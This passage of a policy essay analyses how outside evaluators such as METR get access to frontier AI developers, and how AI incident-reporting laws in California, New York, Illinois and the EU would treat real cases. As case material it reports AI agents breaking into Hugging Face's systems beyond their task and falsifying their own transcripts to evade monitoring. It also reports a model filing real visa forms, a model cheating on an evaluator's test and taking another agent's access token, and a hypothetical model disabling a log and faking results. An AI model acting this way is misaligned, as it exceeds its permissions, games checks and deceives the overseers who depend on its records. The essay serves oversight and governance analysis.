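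If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on 4 November. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates contained no report on the incidents. The list is incomplete, since it also omits METR's investigation at OpenAI. But when The Indian Express covered another METR report in early November, it described the incident investigation as separate and gave no findings from it. A delay of a few weeks is not suspicious, because METR took nine weeks to complete its much narrower review of Anthropic's risk argument in the spring. Without a report, though, nobody can yet compare the results of the wider terms with those of OpenAI's narrow ones.

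### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said both companies were still privately seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October because they feared for their trade secrets. One of those people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

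Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. In practice, redaction may give a developer nearly as much control as approval, because nearly all the useful evidence inside a developer is confidential. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

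The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were considerably better for METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. The company can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld material.

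For the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, companies had no veto but could remove any non-public information about themselves. The October terms also list incidents among the subjects METR may publish on. METR could therefore apparently report an incident that Anthropic had decided not to disclose, though nobody has tested this.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are exceptions, and they could matter a good deal. If Anthropic's lawyers direct an incident investigation, its records may be privileged, and METR might then be unable to see the company's own account of the incident. Architecture matters because METR earlier used information about it to conclude that current models cannot reason at length without writing their reasoning down.

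CNA describes the three excepted categories as off limits to METR, whereas UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as material that Anthropic may redact. Redaction would be less restrictive, because an evaluator that has seen a record can at least say whether it affected the conclusions.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

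- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
- Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader rights to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

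Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. An evaluator that hopes to move past this stage must therefore first write reports that Anthropic approves. This gives it a reason to avoid offending the company in those reports, even if Anthropic never asks it to. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that such privileged access "comes at a cost".

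Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be experts in frontier models and independent of the company, and should hold no equity in it. METR holds no equity in Anthropic, but Anthropic decides who meets the other requirements. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter asking for protection from retaliation, broad access and control over findings. The October terms protect what METR writes, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep giving METR access after an unwelcome report.

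### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and UA.News still described this as a promise in mid-October. On 22 October, METR described the nearest equivalent so far, a three-week exercise that two outsiders ran against OpenAI's internal monitoring. The exercise seriously tested one safeguard, but two visitors with a single task cannot follow a company's incidents from month to month as a resident team can.

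The negotiations also suggest what OpenAI and Anthropic might ask for. One proposal would have a company's employees watch embedded evaluators to prevent leaks. An engineer might then be reluctant to tell an evaluator about a warning that managers had ignored. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had proposed private interviews with staff.

### What readers could check in the November report

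METR worked under another set of terms for its study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

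The best-known result is that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed can give results anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

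Including other developers' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The benchmarks may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR published enough for readers to debate all this. Its broader judgement, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, also rests on evidence that Anthropic removed. The METR team did not all agree, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Readers can't see all the evidence that led METR to favour two over 1.3.

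The unreleased models are another difficulty. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that much harder to argue. But their scores came from Anthropic, and according to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to try the models. Outsiders who rely on METR's account are therefore also relying on Anthropic's measurements.

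The redactions damage the forecast most. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further progress within twelve months. It added that its understanding had changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and that Anthropic had denied a small number of its requests. Anthropic then redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot test a very important conclusion in which METR itself was not confident.

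In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. He argued on safety grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. This is somewhat persuasive, since a list of the methods that worked would be useful to any competitor. However, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and, as he acknowledged, also had a commercial reason to protect the same details, so outsiders cannot tell which reason accounts for which redaction.

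Another evaluator could have checked METR's work without putting the secrets at risk. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. A government institute or a second non-profit could read the full report under the same duty of confidentiality and say publicly whether it agreed. Neither of McCandlish's arguments counts against this, provided that the second evaluator could keep the report safe.

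#### What the access did reveal

METR's access still gave the public information it could not otherwise have had. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a large factor, but less than two. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that it had already passed two. From other figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

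METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by Scripps News. The public wording was not false, but it hid how close the company thought it was to the threshold, and only someone with both versions could have noticed this. Anthropic also let METR publish the comparison, although it embarrassed the company.

An evaluator's formal rights are a poor guide to how much readers will see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. About two weeks later, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the study of its research.

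The difference probably comes from the subject matter. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote a fairly light review based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the later study used information that competitors would want. If so, a developer may let an evaluator describe an agent's misconduct freely but still redact what the evaluator learned about the training that produced it. Those training details would help other developers avoid the same fault.

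### Audits required by law

A developer can decline to sign an agreement with any evaluator, unless a law requires it to accept one. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

An audit can cover things that an incident report leaves out, because a report begins with an event that the developer has noticed and has chosen, or is required, to describe. An auditor can examine periods in which the company noticed nothing, plant a test case to see whether the monitors catch it, and find out who read an old alert. Anthropic could not have reported its January break-in before August because it did not know about it. An auditor who had asked for a list of every test environment with internet access might have found the missing transcripts sooner. At OpenAI, an auditor could have discovered that one team knew about the agents' notes in May, but the leaders handling a related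 security incident in July did not.

But a yearly audit is too slow to replace incident reports, though it can improve the system that produces them. If the auditor finishes in January and an agent breaks into a hospital's system in February, the next audit will come much too late to help the hospital.

An audit also depends on what the auditor may see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their results less reliable. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice. A law that requires an independent audit without defining access would leave the auditor to negotiate for transcripts, much as METR does now.

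Letting companies choose their auditors creates another kind of dependence. In financial auditing, the company usually selects its auditor from licensed firms and pays the fee. It cannot avoid an audit, but it can replace a strict firm with a more accommodating one when the contract ends. If AI audits follow this pattern, developers will be unable to refuse all scrutiny, but auditors will still worry about losing them as clients.

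Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with who may do such work. The original version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer with a certified model would have had a defence against some claims for personal injury or property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's designation, for instance if the body lost its independence from the AI industry.

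This would give a certifier something to lose by being too lenient, but it would also give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, because the certificate would protect them in court even if the model later hurt someone. The arrangement would work only if the attorney general's office understood the technology well enough to recognise a bad certificate before an accident exposed it.

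AB 1405, a more modest proposal, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Enrolment would let the public see who the auditors are, but it would not establish that they can find a fault in a frontier model, and clients would still pay their auditors.

### Who can refuse, and at what cost

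The table compares these arrangements. Blank cells mark missing information.

| Arrangement | Who grants access | Who can end it | Who pays the evaluator | Who controls the text | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's incidents (September) | Anthropic | Either side, after eight weeks | METR's donors | | Bad publicity |
| Embedded METR team (October) | Anthropic | Anthropic or METR | METR's donors | METR, apart from listed redactions | Bad publicity |
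| Study of Anthropic's research (November) | Anthropic, which denied some requests | Finished | METR's donors | METR, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic | Anthropic or the evaluator | | Anthropic must approve | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's pledge | OpenAI | | | OpenAI wants to redact confidential material | Bad publicity |
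| Illinois SB 315 (from 2028) | The developer, because the law requires an audit | The legislature | | | A breach of state law |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | The developer, to a designated body | The developer, or the attorney general by withdrawing the designation | | | No special defence in court |

The new agreements have given evaluators more control over what they write, but have changed the other columns much less. METR can now write most of what it likes about Anthropic, but Anthropic still decides whether METR gets access. Bad publicity from refusing access would hurt a company that has publicly called for outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have, much more than a developer that has not. The White House Accord does little to change this, because it commits its signatories to an outside auditor without setting out how the auditor should work.

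Anthropic has compared the embedded team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but those examiners are more independent. They work for public authorities, and a bank that dislikes an examiner's findings cannot ask the examiner to leave. An evaluator of AI companies would be similarly independent only if the state chose it, guaranteed its access and collected the cost from the industry as a whole. None of the arrangements in the table clearly meets all three conditions.

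### Too few evaluators

METR is better protected from financial pressure than a commercial auditor would be. It doesn't charge developers a fee, and it says donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But a developer can still withhold the free tokens METR uses for much of its analysis, as well as access to models and staff, which METR cannot buy elsewhere. Most smaller evaluators have no comparable reserves and would find it harder to turn down paid work on restrictive terms.

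Staffing is probably a tighter limit than money. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He says employee-level access gives them as many documents as an employee gets, and they will spend most of their time keeping up while also designing their own tests. He adds that banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades.

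Krell's firm sells related services, but the evidence supports him. Three people at OpenAI could not read the transcripts they had, and METR needed about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. The six people at Anthropic may do excellent work on the subjects they choose, but if they reported nothing about other subjects, that would be weak evidence that there were no problems there.

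The companies' fear of leaks could make the shortage worse. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Placing six evaluators at each of the four companies in METR's pilot would then require 24 different people. Evaluators would also lose the chance to recognise a fault at one company that they had just seen at another, which was one of the main benefits of the Frontier Risk Report.

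A licensing system would need even more people, because the state would have to employ some to judge the auditors. Consulting firms such as Accenture can recruit faster than a non-profit, but they would have to learn the work while auditing their clients' models. If Illinois's audits begin in 2028 with only a handful of competent firms, developers will have to compete for those firms or hire inexperienced ones. Regulators will also find it hard to disqualify firms they cannot replace.

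## What should trigger a report: harm done or behaviour seen?

Auditors can look for problems that a developer has missed, but a duty to report begins only when an event meets a legal definition. The wording of that definition therefore largely determines what a government learns and when.

Legislators can define a reportable event by the harm it did or by the behaviour someone saw. A harm trigger requires a company to report when a person has died or a system has been seriously damaged. Such reports are few, and there is seldom any dispute about whether a death occurred, but they come too late to prevent the harm. A behaviour trigger requires a company to report that a model switched off a monitor or lied to its testers, even if nobody was harmed. This gives earlier warning, but most such behaviour leads to no harm, and someone has to judge which cases matter.

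Three American states and the European Union have enacted rules, and all of them lean towards harm.

| Rule | First report due | Recipient | Secrecy | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymous yearly summary from January 2027 | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymous yearly summary from January 2028 | From 1 January 2027 |
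| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymous yearly summary from January 2029 | From 2027 or 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (most capable general-purpose models) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | Confidential under Article 78 | Since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
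| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk uses such as hiring) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | Confidential under Article 78 | In practice from December 2027 |

### California: three kinds of harm and one kind of behaviour

SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

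- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

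A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

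The second category therefore requires a disaster, and the first and third require at least one injury. Stealing the weights of the most capable model would not trigger the first category if nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, has nearly the same list but leaves out the words about death and injury.

The emergency deadline has a similar weakness because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An agent that had seized control of a hospital's computers but had not yet hurt a patient would not fall into the third category, even though that is when the hospital would most need the warning.

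A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report later, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that deadlines force companies to explain events before they understand them. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page offers a confidential portal that members of the public can also use.

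The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under the act if it fails to do so.

### New York and Illinois: a faster clock

New York's legislators began with a broader trigger. In the bill they passed in 2025, "safety incidents" included events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). One kind of event, in the New York State Senate text, was a frontier model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. Much of what happened in 2026 would fit that description, and the only dispute would have been whether an unrequested break-in showed an increased risk of critical harm.

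Governor Kathy Hochul preferred California's approach. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders accepted a later rewrite that would largely follow California's language, but won a 72-hour deadline instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed. They also won a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas the California law and Hochul's proposal required certainty. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's four categories word for word.

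When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could spend weeks investigating before conceding that it had discovered one. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it starts when the company learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company can't postpone the start by declining to reach a conclusion. But the belief must still be that one of the four listed events has happened, so New York will receive reports of the same kinds of event as California, only sooner.

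The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. Large developers will share the cost of the office that receives the reports. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Illinois also requires incident reports. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the four categories, starts the 72-hour reporting period once there is reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and sets the same maximum fines as New York.

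It is less clear when this duty begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists incident reports among the duties under the date 1 January 2028. But in the act, that date applies to developers' published safety frameworks and yearly audits, and the section on incidents gives no date. Under Illinois's general rule, a bill that passes before June without an effective date takes effect the following January. The legislature passed this one on 29 May, so the duty may well start on 1 January 2027. Either date is too late for the incidents of 2026.

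### Europe: lower thresholds and more detail

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must report relevant information about serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

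The act defines a serious incident by the harm that results: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Its threshold for property damage is far below the billion dollars California sets.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. According to act legal, a signatory has:

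- two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a cyberattack;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The five-day category is the most interesting for agents because it requires a breach but no injury or minimum amount of damage. It also goes beyond the harms in the act's definition, so a company that had not signed could argue that a cyberattack without serious consequences is not a serious incident.

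ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that a reasonable suspicion is enough for the infrastructure category, and that the fifteen days start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. That starting point would suit the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI noticed the attack as a possible customer before tracing it to its own agents.

The Code calls for much more information than the state laws do. The first report covers the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can add root causes and related patterns, including data on near misses, later. It updates the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also watch news reports, research papers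 and incident databases for signs of incidents, as the Future of Life Institute explains, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code explains that tracking events in advance is useful because evidence may be overwritten before a company learns of an incident. It also states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker protection than the US Moran bill offers, because it does not stop anyone from using the report as evidence.

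Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, to report to national authorities (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Under draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), this duty covers widespread infringements as well as serious incidents. The general deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

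The duty in Article 73 has hardly anything to cover until the high-risk rules apply. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes an amending regulation of July 2026 that postponed those rules. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### Three cases under these rules

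The definitions are easier to judge when applied to real events. Two of the cases below happened, and the third is a simplified version of behaviour that evaluators have often seen.

| Case | California's SB 53 | EU Article 55 and the Code | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Not reportable as harm; arguable as deception | Reportable under the Code | "Death or bodily injury"; "materially increased"; "cyberattacks" |
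| Visa applications | Not reportable | Almost certainly not reportable | "Against the frontier developer"; "serious harm" |
| Deception inside a sandbox | Depends on the test and on what the model did | Not reportable as an incident | "Designed to elicit this behavior"; "materially increased" |

The reporting duties in New York and Illinois use the same definition as California's, so they would give the same results, but neither was in force. Article 73 would not apply to any of the three cases, because of the postponement and because none involved an AI system in one of the listed high-risk uses.

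#### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's live systems in July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect. The law explicitly mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but this attack probably did not fit any of its three harm categories. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

Deception is a closer fit. The investigators from METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which OpenAI could have used to monitor them. The exemption for tests probably would not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym tests hacking skill and the law exempts only tests designed to elicit the deception. The agents also submitted malicious code under a harmless description, but that deceived Hugging Face, and the law counts only deception against the developer.

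Someone would still have to decide whether the false entries demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Every false entry the investigators found was a small trial, so OpenAI could plausibly answer no. A regulator could reply that the law is meant to catch exactly this kind of case, in which hundreds of agents attack a company and can falsify their own records. The text of SB 53 does not settle the matter, because it neither defines "materially increased" nor specifies what to compare the risk with.

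If the attack did qualify, the deadline would depend on which discovery started the 15-day period. OpenAI found the stolen credentials on 20 July, which would make the deadline 4 August, but the investigators did not learn of the false entries until mid-August. A developer may therefore know of a break-in for weeks before anyone finds the deception that makes it reportable. New York's wording would have raised the same problem, because its 72 hours would have run from when OpenAI had reasonable grounds to believe a reportable incident had occurred.

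The answer is much simpler under the European rules. The Code's five-day deadline covers cyberattacks, so OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July if that period began on 20 July. However, most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, and the AI Act's duties apply to companies that place models on the European market. The Code extends risk management to development before release, but it is less certain that an incident involving only an unreleased model would be reportable. OpenAI could not easily rely on that uncertainty, because the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The reporting duty was in force at the time, though the Commission could not yet enforce it.

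#### The visa applications

When Anthropic's research model submitted real visa forms instead of practice ones, it hurt nobody and damaged nothing. SB 53's fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developer, does not fit either, because published accounts do not suggest that the model deceived Anthropic, and any false information went to the State Department.

The result is almost the same under the European rules. Twenty incomplete applications that no official processed are not serious harm to property or health. They might conceivably have infringed fundamental rights if the forms contained real people's data and EU law protected those people, but there is no public evidence of this.

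If the model filed most of the forms in August 2025, as PJ Media reports, it did so before SB 53 became law. California's reporting deadline runs from the date a company discovers an incident, and the act does not say whether a company must report an older incident that it discovers after the law took effect. This gap makes no difference in this case, but it could matter for other incidents found in old transcripts.

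Even a behaviour trigger might have missed this case. Filling in a form on a public website does not obviously fit any behaviour listed in the Moran bill. The voluntary federal guidance of October comes closest to covering the event, which looks much like what the agencies define as a control incident. The event that led the White House to demand compulsory reporting therefore falls outside the reporting duties that legislators have enacted, and perhaps outside the leading proposal too.

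#### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a developer's staff give a model a programming task in a sealed sandbox. The model cannot finish it, so it switches off a log, fakes the result and tells the testers that everything worked, but nothing leaves the sandbox.

SB 53 can cover this case only under its fourth category. Switching off the log is clearly an attempt to subvert monitoring, but faking a result might only be cheating. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception would not apply to an ordinary programming test. The developer would then have to decide whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could probably conclude that faking one programming result falls below that threshold, but the same conduct would be much harder to dismiss in a test of whether the model could help build a biological weapon.

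Who ran the test may also matter. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on a test run by METR, not OpenAI. The law counts deception only if it is against the developer, and it does not mention evaluators. A court might treat a contracted evaluator as standing in for the developer, but a company's lawyers could reasonably argue otherwise.

No European duty to report incidents would apply, because the case involves no serious harm or security breach. If a serious incident followed, the developer might have to mention the earlier deception as part of a pattern. By then, this information would mainly help explain the incident, since it would come too late to serve as a warning.

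### Whether anyone reported the incidents of 2026

The record is better for Europe than for California, since OpenAI reported both the German wiki and the attack on Hugging Face to the Commission. The published accounts give no filing dates, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline. They also do not show that OpenAI thought it had to report, because a company may notify a regulator as a precaution.

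It is not publicly known whether any company filed a report under SB 53. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the lack of public information doesn't show that California received none. The state's first yearly summary, due from 1 January 2027, may give a total. A total of zero would not prove that a company had broken the law, since the year's best-known incidents may not have met the law's definition of a reportable incident.

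### The argument for a wider trigger

*Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026), published soon after the summer's disclosures, identifies the problem for American legislators as serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. The three cases support this. SB 53 clearly covers catastrophes, but it is at best unclear whether it covers a model attacking another company. A regulator that receives only reports of injuries and disasters will have little to study until one happens, and it will not learn which safeguards were failing beforehand.

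Reporting rules are also limited by which models they cover. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, because the danger also depends on how much autonomy an agent has, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. They add that developers often cannot observe what happens to open-weight models after release. The businesses that run those models would have to report as well. According to their article, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, so requiring every user to report would cover far more organisations than the handful that train frontier models.

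Rules that assume a single cause are especially hard to apply to incidents involving several agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident through one failure. Its examples include pricing software in Germany's fuel market, where programs reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement, and the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes.

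These examples show that harm can arise from interactions, though neither involved agents like those of 2026. A stronger example comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token from another developer's agent. Neither developer could have reconstructed this from its own records alone. If each company had to report only serious harm caused by its own model, both could have concluded they had nothing to report.

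Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite a cyberattack, described by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to Claude without the full context. No single task would clearly have been reportable under the draft guidance. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the Commission to recognise interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events, and to open confidential channels for users, researchers and whistleblowers.

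The first of these changes is fairly simple to write. The rule could require a company to report when it reasonably believes that its model contributed to an incident, even if another system also did. Cumulative harm is much harder to write a rule for, because something like a rise in fuel prices has no obvious start from which a company could count 72 hours.

### Too many reports, and triggers in tiers

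The Frontier Model Forum argues against a broad trigger because it would bury the few serious reports among trivial ones. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts shows that this concern is reasonable. The first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for review, all of which would go to a regulator that asked for everything suspicious. The search ended with only the four serious incidents the company already knew about.

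The state laws would make such a flood of reports worse, because they require officials to review every report from a developer and let them skip only those from the public. In Europe, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties, but the current computing threshold may soon cover hundreds of models.

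Fines can increase the number of reports, because a company that may owe millions for failing to report, but nothing for reporting unnecessarily, will tend to file when in doubt. It can also hide an embarrassing event among many dull ones without breaking any rule.

However, this is an argument against treating every lie by a model as an emergency, which a wider trigger need not do. A small office could read the 44 incidents in METR's Frontier Risk Report in a week. A legal duty would produce more incident reports, but METR's report suggests that someone can sort important behaviour from routine behaviour.

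Lawmakers could do some of this sorting in advance by using several triggers with different deadlines. Parts of such a system already exist. The Code varies its deadlines with the harm and, as act legal notes, lets a company group similar incidents into one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. California and New York also require large developers to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A combined system could have three tiers:

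- Within 72 hours, a developer would report any injury, and any case in which its agent entered, altered or sent unauthorised material to a system outside the developer's control. The first notice would contain only basic facts.
- Within about a month, it would report behaviour that defeated one of its own safeguards without outside effect, such as disabling a monitor or copying model weights, together with an explanation and the relevant transcripts.
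- Every three months, it would report totals for more common behaviour, such as lying about a finished task, with a few typical examples.

The first tier covers breaches of a boundary, which are almost as easy to recognise as injuries and usually come earlier. Nobody would need to estimate catastrophic risk before reporting the attack on Hugging Face. The visa applications would also go in the first tier, as one short report covering all twenty forms. The model that switched off its log would go in the second tier, while one that only faked its result would be counted in the quarterly totals.

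Even with tiers, developers would still make the first judgement about where each case belongs. A company could describe a disabled monitor as a software fault, or count a serious deception only in its quarterly totals. An agency or independent auditor would therefore have to check a random sample of lowest-tier cases against the transcripts. The quarterly figures would also need to show how many runs the developer had examined and how. Otherwise a company with good monitoring would appear to have worse models than one that rarely checked.

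Legislators would have to revise the boundaries as agents change. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of how it defines frontier models and their developers, but not of how it defines a critical safety incident. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in its yearly report, first due in 2028.

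## Does confidentiality bring more and better reports?

The American state laws and the EU's AI Act keep incident reports out of public view. Supporters of confidentiality argue that people and companies report more, and more honestly, when their reports stay confidential and cannot be used to punish them. Opponents reply that secrecy mainly protects whoever filed the report, and that faults persist because outsiders never hear of them.

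Civil aviation has tried both approaches, and much of its experience goes back to one crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the incident, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

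The first crew's candour therefore did not help TWA's passengers. More reports are not necessarily better ones, and even good reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them, so more reports, better reports and fewer accidents each need separate evidence.

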